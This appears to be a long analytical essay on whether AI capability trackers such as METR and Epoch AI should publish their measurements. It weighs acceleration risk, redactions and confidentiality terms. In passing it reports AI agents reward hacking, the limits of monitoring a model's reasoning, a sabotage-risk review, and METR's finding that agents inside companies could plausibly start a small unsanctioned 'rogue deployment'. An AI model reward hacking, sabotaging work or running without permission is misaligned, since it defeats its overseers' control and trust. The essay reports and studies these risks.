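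Whether this refutes Christiano's expectation depends on what counts as human-level usefulness. Agents were doing a lot of commercial programming by July 2026. But according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded in November that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. So serious reward hacking came after agents had become very useful but before they could replace leading researchers.

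Christiano did better when he predicted that models would gain more and more from reasoning step by step. The faster rise of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index supports this prediction. Readable reasoning should also make agents easier to supervise. However, when Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview, oversights it discovered late put it at risk of overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning.

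### What would have happened anyway

Another reply argued that whether publishing is justified depends almost entirely on its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it makes to what readers know or do. The example was ChaosGPT, an agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. If people are going to build such agents soon, it is clearly better for an evaluator to test one first under controlled conditions. Building a more capable version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to defend. An evaluator often can't know in advance whether others would soon have built the same agent.

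Christiano used this kind of argument to lower his estimate of the harm. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people had independently thought of prompting a model to reason step by step, so no single publication can have sped up that discovery by much. But the same argument can also lower the estimate of the benefits. Suppose a tracker reports in March that AI agents can now run a small company's accounts, which the developer would otherwise have announced in May. Officials gain two months to prepare, but the report has no effect on them if they do nothing before the summer. Investors who talk to the developer's staff may have known since February, in which case the report has no effect on them.

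Shevlane and Dafoe warn about publishers who use each other as an excuse. Their warning also applies here, and it extends to developers who build something dangerous because they expect their rivals to build it.

### Who learns more

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on outsiders learning more than insiders. METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published on 5 November 2026, is a good test of this. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work, which is harder to score.

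In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that much the same was happening. Outsiders therefore learned more than insiders, as Christiano predicted. They also seem to have believed an independent organisation after discounting what the companies said, which is a benefit even when the information is not new.

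Anthropic nevertheless removed a lot from the report before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was about safety.

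The safety reason is still plausible, and it means that Christiano's premise works well for headline figures but much less well for explanations of them. Researchers at a rival company can do little with the news that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but they could copy the methods behind the speedup. Some of the same details would help outsiders judge whether the speedup will continue. According to Zvi, the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down.

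Publishing also benefits outsiders only if they learn something true from it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, many people on social media panicked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that a 16-hour horizon did not show that the model could do most things a person can do in 16 hours. A reader who makes that mistake may support sensible precautions for the wrong reason, and may stop listening after discovering the mistake.

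AI companies can react to a published measurement even when they learn nothing from it. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in the Indian Express, reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. These companies already know how good their own models are, but customers and investors see the scores too. Christiano's argument covers only what people learn from a measurement, so it leaves out this competition for status.

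### OpenAI asks forecasters about GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate how much the launch would speed up AI development. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters for their records in forecasting competitions rather than for their knowledge of AI. They predicted how changes to the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

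The forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. It also said recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect, especially when people can try a new capability for themselves. A separate analysis found that the release's most likely international effect would be greater demand for competing products in other countries.

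OpenAI's report does not give the number of forecasters, the indicators or the size of any predicted effect, so nobody can score the predictions. OpenAI itself called the approach experimental. The exercise shows that a company can pose the question in a form that forecasters can answer, but it is weak evidence about the answer.

This evidence is even weaker as a guide for trackers, because delaying a chart doesn't stop companies from selling the models on it, while delaying GPT-4 would have kept the product from customers. The finding on publicity is more relevant, because trackers choose whether to promote a result with a press campaign or only post it on a web page.

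A tracker could repeat the exercise with a better design by asking forecasters to predict how much investors will put into agent companies in the next quarter, both if a report comes out and if it doesn't. It could publish both sets of predictions and later score the set whose condition came true. The other set would remain untestable, but over many reports the tracker would at least learn whether its forecasters were any good at predicting investment.

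### Did a measurement restrain Anthropic?

People who argue that measurement reduces risk can cite Claude Mythos Preview as evidence. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to a few partners, for use in cyber defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that it was more capable than earlier models.

The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,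 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

The published evaluation cannot have caused the restriction, because it refers to Anthropic's announcement. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read it at the time as independent support for Anthropic's earlier claims. An unpublished version of the results may have played some part. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had early access, and Anthropic lists government organisations among the outside testers whose results it used in its overall risk assessment.

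Anthropic's own tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic says that it restricted the release "based on these findings", although its safety policy did not require it to. This is good evidence that measuring a capability can lead a company to hold back a product, but it is not evidence that publishing the measurement does so, since Anthropic would have had the same test results if no tracker had ever published anything.

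Keeping Mythos Preview from the public probably gave defenders some time, but it did not stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage its systems.

Publication could also have helped by persuading organisations to improve their defences. The institute advised them to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. If a bank acted on this advice, that would be a real benefit. But nobody appears to have counted the organisations that did, and the advice would have been sound without the evaluation. The evidence that METR's chart influenced investors is about as weak, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss it while accepting that publication improved defences.

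Some people who want AI development to slow down doubt that this kind of restraint helps. They argue that if Anthropic had released the model too early and criminals had used it to hack a bank, governments might have reacted with strict laws. That is possible, but releasing the model for that reason would mean accepting certain harm to the victims for the sake of laws that might never come.

### The calls to slow down

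Amodei called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models on 12 September 2026, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Infobae, he was persuaded by the attack on Hugging Face and by the speed of progress since the middle of the year, driven partly by AI systems that help to build their successors. He runs one of the companies where this progress is happening, so he could see it without published trends, and he would have heard about the attack in any case. His call therefore does not appear to be a benefit of the trackers' work, though it would have been a major one if published trends had persuaded him.

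Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is similar in this respect. He opens his case by observing that in four years models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A chief executive would know this from his own staff.

Amodei's proposed remedy gives trackers a larger role. He suggested placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside Anthropic, with desks, badges and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control; the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Years of published trends may have made these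 men, or their audiences, readier to agree, but no evidence shows that they did.

The essay also committed Anthropic to very little slowing. Infobae notes that evaluators let others check what the company does, which is different from slowing down, and that Amodei's other proposals depend on rival companies and foreign governments. Less than two months later, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed.

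That finding could still produce the clearest case so far of a published measurement leading to restraint. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR has since found that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic has promised a report on where it stands. If it changes its plans and cites METR's figures, outsiders will be able to trace the decision to a measurement much more directly than they can today.

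### Whether forecasts change decisions at all

Weighing the risks and benefits of publishing would matter less if forecasts had little effect on anyone. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, argues that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting of all kinds without demonstrably improving decisions. The author thinks people keep funding it because it is fun and feels productive.

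The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, and has reached senior American national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. The public example he gave is modest. Coefficient Giving, a funder, paid for better benchmarks partly because the institute's forecasters had predicted that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing ones. The confidential examples may be more important, but outsiders can give them no more weight than a rumour that *AI 2027* swayed an investor.

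In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a defender of AI forecasting argued that forecasts are supposed to establish common knowledge and show who predicts well, and need not be directly useful for important decisions. So far, they have not settled whom to believe about when powerful AI will arrive. The defender cited an analysis in which forecasters who expected it before 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it later.

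Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that the exact date hardly matters. If a country needs new laws before AI can replace most workers, it needs the same laws whether that is five years away or seven. An investor may care much more about the two-year difference, because it can turn a good investment into a bad one. Making a forecast very precise might therefore speed up AI development while adding little to the benefits of publishing.

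However, some public decisions depend on a difference of a few years. The next American presidential term begins in January 2029, so which officials need to understand the risk depends on whether the forecast falls before or after that date. Timing also affects whether donors should spend their money now and whether a student who wants to work on AI safety has time for a doctorate. A range of two or three years is usually precise enough for these decisions.

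## How organisations review, word and limit what they publish

Anyone who thinks a forecast can change decisions, even slightly, has to decide what to leave out and how to word the rest. Trackers have said little publicly about how they do this. METR has published a note on wording and a summary of its confidentiality rules, but the best evidence of Epoch AI's approach is what its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in online discussions in 2022 and 2025. Such remarks are often franker than a formal policy, but they can go out of date without anyone announcing it.

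### Epoch AI's right to object

Soon after Epoch AI launched in 2022, a reader asked how it chose its projects and presented the results. The Economist had used its work under the title "The blessings of scale", and the reader worried that such coverage could make people more eager to build larger models.

Sevilla replied that staff announce when they intend to publish a paper or blog post, and that any of them can object. They then discuss the objection and don't publish if they conclude that the harm outweighs the benefits. If they can't agree, they ask some trusted partners for advice. Epoch AI shares some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

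When the reader then asked how often anyone had objected, Epoch AI said that staff had held three in-depth discussions about particular products, and that none of the discussions had led to a substantive change. But at least three times it had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

The decisions that mattered therefore seem to have come before the formal discussions. This is partly a good sign, because researchers give up an idea more readily than a finished paper. But one person may be able to drop an idea without anyone else considering its benefits, whereas a finished paper goes to the whole staff. The three discussions also don't show whether the procedure works, because Epoch AI's authors may have been careful enough to leave little to object to, or their colleagues may have been reluctant to block finished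 work.

Under this procedure, Epoch AI publishes unless somebody notices a problem. That is reasonable for a table of training costs, which rarely needs debate. It is riskier for something like the map of data centres, because judging the danger requires knowledge of physical security that few AI researchers have.

Another reader objected to the question about refusals, arguing that an organisation with secret projects might have to lie about them, but later withdrew the objection. Epoch AI could avoid the problem by publishing a yearly count of the projects it had dropped or edited, without describing them. It doesn't appear to have published such a count or a newer version of the procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether it still follows the published one.

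### Accepting some acceleration

In 2025 Jonathan Claybrough argued in an online discussion that Epoch AI was probably making an AI catastrophe more likely. He said it told investors and policymakers that AI was hugely important to the economy, pointed out the bottlenecks they would have to work around, and built benchmarks that developers could optimise for. He saw little in its work that offset this risk. In a recent podcast episode, Epoch AI's researchers had talked at length about AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years without hinting at any danger. Claybrough asked what he was missing and suggested several innocent explanations.

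Sevilla answered in a personal capacity and warned that other managers might not endorse his answer. He said Epoch AI was willing to publish some work that plausibly speeds up AI development, such as FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, and a paper on distributed training, which spreads the training of one model over many chips. He thought reliable evidence about AI would improve other people's discussions and decisions enough to justify this. Christiano had defended a similar tradeoff in 2023 and guessed at the size of both the benefit and the harm, but Sevilla gave no estimate.

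Sevilla also said that Epoch AI's management had chosen not to talk publicly about AI's risks or work on measuring them. The managers disagreed about how large the risks were, thought the subject would alienate sceptics, and found the evidence too weak to write about comfortably. Some people had hoped that Epoch AI would gain influence first and warn the public later. Sevilla rejected that plan and said that people should expect Epoch AI to talk about risk about as much as it already did, even as its influence grew.

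Over two years he had also become more sceptical of the risks, partly because AI was developing more gradually than he had expected a decade earlier, though he still took them seriously. He now favoured slightly faster development, partly so that his parents and friends could benefit, but this made him very nervous because he considered his beliefs brittle.

This matters for the 2022 review procedure, in which staff compare a text's harms with its benefits. A colleague who wants AI to slow down would count a month of acceleration as a harm, while someone with the views Sevilla held in 2025 might count it as a small benefit. They could agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about publishing it. Staff can't settle that disagreement through review unless the organisation first decides whether acceleration counts as a harm, and Epoch AI says its staff are split on the question.

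Other readers defended the silence about risk. One argued that few people listen to such a specialised podcast without already knowing the arguments about danger, and that explaining where AI is heading is useful even without a warning. A critic agreed that not every episode needed a warning, but thought that listeners who never heard one would conclude that well-informed people weren't worried. The reply was that many well-informed people express their worry publicly, so listeners would see the disagreement and look into it. Nobody had surveyed the audience, so they were all guessing. The defence is more convincing for a specialist podcast than for a chart that newspapers reprint, because many newspaper readers will not know about the disagreement.

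### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work with AI. Besiroglu had been Epoch AI's associate director since its launch. One reader later called Claybrough's post "extremely prescient".

A critic of the departure said that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. The critic argued that people in AI safety had talked freely to Epoch AI but would stop if its staff might use what they learned to profit from the AI boom, and that funders would also have less reason to support it. An Epoch AI employee answered that people will naturally use their knowledge for whatever they think best, and that a safety community that relied only on forecasts from its own advocates would be in an intellectual bubble.

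Another participant distinguished narrow confidentiality rules, like the one that forbids a doctor to reveal a patient's records, from a general rule against using knowledge in ways that the people who shared it would dislike. An organisation can enforce a narrow rule, but the general one is much harder to follow or enforce. The general rule would also have bound the employees who left OpenAI over safety and then criticised the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo could hardly have written *AI 2027* under it.

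The critic eventually said that the real offence was recklessly speeding up AI, and gave no example of the founders misusing confidential information. This weakens the charge of broken trust, but not the worry about acceleration. Reviewing publications can do little about acceleration, because even if Epoch AI withheld every doubtful paper, its researchers would still take their skills with them when they left. Another commenter thought that Epoch AI should have avoided harmful projects, and gave tests of how well AI uses a computer as an example. This is more practical than screening staff by their opinions, but managers would have to agree on which projects are harmful.

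### What METR left off its chart

METR tries to limit the side effects of its March 2025 time-horizon chart mostly through presentation. The METR researcher who compared time horizons with chip roadmaps later said that METR does not colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard, that its paper discusses risks in several sections, and that it has added caveats and follow-up studies. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, though largely to protect the benchmark.

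These choices have very little downside for METR. They haven't stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from competing over time horizons, but the caveats help readers who would otherwise mistake a time horizon for how long AI can work alone.

The researcher also mentioned three harsher options: releasing numbers less often, making a worse benchmark and seeking less publicity. The researcher found none of them appealing at the time but thought they might become so. The researcher argued that the companies, unlike the public, already expect AI to improve itself, so publication mainly informs the public.

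Releasing numbers less often would hurt outsiders most. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a chart that METR updated once a year would understate it by a factor of about seven just before each update, and only the developers would know the current figure. A deliberately worse benchmark would mislead everyone who uses it, including the people who set safeguards. METR's measure has already become less informative unintentionally, because its tasks are now too easy for the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that even the expanded task set was nearly saturated by February 2026. Publicising the chart less would damage the evidence least, but professional investors would still find it, while much of the public would not.

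METR's founder, Beth Barnes, made a broader case for publishing in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. She said that METR had discussed the danger of speeding up AI a lot internally. She used to think that safety work progressed at a fixed rate, so any speed-up in AI left less time for it. She now thinks that awareness of AI's capabilities drives both safety work and AI progress. For example, if a publication brought a dangerous capability forward by two months but a law against its misuse forward by six, the law would have four more months to take effect before the capability arrived.

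Barnes also explained why METR doesn't simply brief officials in private. Officials who can't judge a technical result themselves look at how other technical people react to it, and those people can react only if they have seen it. This is a good reason to publish results, though it applies less to hazardous details, which few people need to form an opinion.

She was less convincing about scale. She found it "overly prideful" to assume that a tiny team could substantially speed up companies worth billions, and pointed out that METR could sell its evaluations for very large sums if they were that useful to developers. But team size matters little if the chart works by persuading investors, since one graph can influence a great deal of money. METR is also no longer tiny, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Mechanize's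 founders are betting that AI companies will pay for training environments and tests.

Barnes said that METR tries to make easy concessions even to worries it doesn't share, but that safety researchers can "tie themselves in knots" over possible harm and end up doing nothing. Leaving out company colours is one such concession, but it is little evidence of what METR would do if a concession required a large sacrifice.

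### Choosing a title for a chart

In August 2025 METR published a note on how it communicates surprising results. Its main example was a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers expected the tools to make them faster and afterwards believed they had, but they worked more slowly when allowed to use them.

METR expected that people would share the main chart widely and that most of them would read nothing else. It first considered using the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, for the chart. That title is accurate but doesn't include the result, so readers would have drawn their own conclusions while knowing less about the study than METR did.

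The next candidate centred on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup". It emphasised the gap between what programmers believed and what happened, which was statistically stronger than the slowdown, whose confidence interval came close to zero. The gap was also more likely to hold for other programmers and newer tools. The phrase would also have avoided encouraging people to think that AI is useless. METR worried about doing so because many of its researchers believe that AI is advancing quickly and that humanity is unprepared.

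METR rejected a title that played down the slowdown because the slowdown was a real measured result and partly conflicted with METR's own work on time horizons. If its researchers were overestimating AI, such a title would have hidden evidence of their mistake. They started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as would fit in a title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the numbers of programmers and tasks.

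The context proved useful because the finding that early-2025 tools slowed one group of experts still stands, even though it would now be wrong to say simply that AI slows programmers down. By February 2026, METR's newer data suggested that recent models speed programmers up. METR also found that its method no longer worked well, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

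METR applied the same test to its earlier work. Many people had read the time-horizon paper as a claim about all tasks, though its researchers were comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished that the blog post had been clearer. The blog post's lack of clarity mattered because many more people read a blog post than a paper.

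The note says that METR generally puts accuracy ahead of influence, and it is almost entirely about preventing misunderstanding. It gives no rule for results that readers understand correctly and use to speed up AI. This wasn't a serious risk with the title of the programmers' study, because news that AI slows people down is unlikely to attract investment. The time-horizon chart does carry that risk, and the only public explanation of METR's choices about it comes from one researcher's personal comments.

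### From secrecy to redaction

Trackers that test unreleased models also need permission from the companies that own them. METR's first published evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, took place under confidentiality agreements. METR later explained that the evaluations were informal pilots, not audits, and that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. It also had no formal authority to raise an alarm if it found something worrying. A company could therefore have kept the results secret whether or not they were reassuring.

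METR now labels each evaluation in its public list as either a partnership or work with no company involvement, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows. For example, it tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 without the company's involvement. Readers can use the labels to see which results could be subject to an agreement.

In February 2026, METR published an outline of its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR (METR, 2026). Researchers refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on its evaluation can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR tells staff not to confirm that it lacks access to a model, because a series of such answers would reveal which models it can access.

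Two of the rules limit what METR's staff can forecast. They should avoid betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside information on, since a confident bet could reveal it. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain capability. The rules are sensible, but they keep some of the best-informed forecasters quiet on these subjects. OpenAI similarly limited what Kokotajlo could speculate about in public, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the sequel he had promised to an earlier forecast appeared only after he left.

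METR gained the right to publish much more during 2026. In March, METR (2026) released its review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had shown METR the unredacted text, and the review covers the redactions in the public version, so readers who can't see the missing passages can at least learn what an independent reviewer thought of them.

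The Frontier Risk Report followed in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and examine non-public evidence, including how the companies used them internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation (METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR made public, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

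A company that can approve the evidence in a report, but not its conclusions, still has some influence over what the report conveys. If it allowed the reassuring evidence and withheld the alarming evidence, a careful reader would underestimate the danger even if every sentence in the report were true. There is no sign that any of the four companies did this. METR can reduce the risk by basing its conclusions on all the evidence it saw and stating where the published evidence is less complete.

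In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company remove non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates, and that METR's own researchers partly disagreed.

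Readers should trust the 80% less than the doubling because it is much harder to check. The doubling rests largely on test scores for successive models, and the public report describes how the trend in those scores steepened around October 2025. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so an investor or official who quotes it is relying on METR's reputation.

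### Who may publish what in October 2026

The terms for newer arrangements were still changing that autumn. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had endorsed editorial independence in September. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

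Ten days later Anthropic announced terms for the six METR employees who work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and its practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material remain off limits.

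Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some control makes sense for biology, which has more details that nobody should publish. But requiring approval gives the company more power than a right to redact would. Readers can see when a report has been redacted, but if the company withholds approval, they may never learn that the report exists.

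OpenAI says its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which is the minimum readers need. Giving a reason for each redaction would also help readers distinguish a trade secret from a method for breaking into computers. Companies will sometimes claim safety when the real reason is commercial, and an evaluator who has read the redacted passage is well placed to object.

### Defaults and schedules elsewhere

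Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets the opposite default from Epoch AI's. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers and users, assigns every new project its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely must justify doing so. It calls this "differential publishing". The default suits research that might teach someone how to build a deceptive model. An organisation that tracks general trends would mostly delay harmless figures by adopting it, and if nobody argued for releasing a useful result, outsiders would never learn of it.

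The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published a policy on what it withholds. It publishes forecasts and explains why they change. In April 2026 it tentatively planned quarterly updates, and reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this milestone as when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The date moved partly because the team had switched to METR's revised time horizons.

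Publishing updates on a regular schedule is a good safeguard against selective reporting, provided the project keeps to it. If forecasters published only when their dates moved closer, every update would be alarming to readers and encouraging to investors. Explaining why a forecast changed also helps, because readers can then see how much of the change comes from new models and how much from a revised measure.

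In July 2026, 15 months after publishing *AI 2027*, the project also proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Publishing the proposal with the scenario, as Saffron Huang had suggested, would have made it harder for readers to treat the forecast as a schedule, but some would then have dismissed the forecast as campaigning.

The table compares the practices for which there is public evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute and the UK AI Security Institute may well have written rules, so "not examined" does not mean they have none.

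| Organisation and evidence | Who decides | What it withholds | Main reason | Does it report refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (director's comments, 2022 and 2025) | Staff, with advice from trusted outsiders if they disagree | Some projects and passages, and public work on AI risk | Harm greater than benefit, unwanted attention, and weak evidence or disagreement about risk | A rough count in 2022, when a reader asked |
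| METR, own research (2025 note and a researcher's comments) | METR, though no named decision-maker is public | Many test tasks, company colours and a leaderboard | Protecting the benchmark and limiting hype | The researcher explained the choices, but METR gives no count |
| METR, work with companies (2026 policy and reports) | METR decides its conclusions, and companies can withhold non-public evidence | Details of unreleased models and some evidence | Trade secrets, and avoiding help to other developers | Yes, METR has said when important evidence was missing |
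| AI Futures Project (2026 practice) | No policy found | No policy found | No policy found | No policy found |
| Apollo Research (2025 norms) | The published norms name nobody | Each new project, until someone makes the case for sharing it | Risk if some readers gained access | The published norms don't mention it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
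| UK AI Security Institute | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

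## Why some want a second independent source, and what makes one independent

When a company redacts the evidence behind an estimate, readers have to rely on the judgement of the organisation that saw it. They could check that judgement against a second source, meaning another organisation's independent measurement. Few such sources exist, and some that look independent share tasks, data or funders with the first.

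### Who is asking for more evaluators

Most people who want more measurement worry about AI companies testing their own models. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She said this can bias the results and limit how far they apply beyond particular settings (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

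In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls for outside audits of all the leading developers. He co-founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to work out how to make such audits effective. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, comes closest to asking for a second source. In its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, it asks each leading company to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them report where their conclusions differ. A government that saw only one evaluator's report would not know if another expert had looked at the same model and disagreed.

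One funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had a similar worry about quality. It argued in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play. Many safety commitments take effect only when a model reaches a certain capability, so they depend on accurate tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

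### A famous chart with few long tasks

METR's time-horizon chart shows why a single source can be fragile. The original test suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered in 2025. The enlarged suite of January 2026 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take.

The same models got different results on the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better, but also thinks it measures a slightly different trend because its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

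In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tested how much other reasonable choices would affect the results. In one test, it counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than the model's real performance, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR's formula uses one number for how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model sometimes fails very easy tasks, the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which then drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

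A handful of tasks can have an even larger effect. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human completion times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than labelled, because the highest values in noisy data are often overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

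METR publishes wide error ranges, and most of these alternatives fall within them. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR in January that they had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The long-run trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon, because horizons have grown more than 10,000-fold since 2019. The latest point is the least reliable part of the chart for an investor or minister to plan around.

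Some forecasts reuse another organisation's data. The AI Futures Project builds on METR's time-horizon data, so an error in METR's long tasks would affect the dates both organisations forecast. A reader who saw the two forecasts agree might wrongly count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Companies that measure their own automation

The public knows even less about how far AI has automated AI research, because the main figures come from the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models tend to overrate work that resembles their own, the 26% is too high. People outside the company can't check this because they don't have the records.

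OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Anthropic reports a share of its work and OpenAI reports a milestone, so readers can't use one to check the other.

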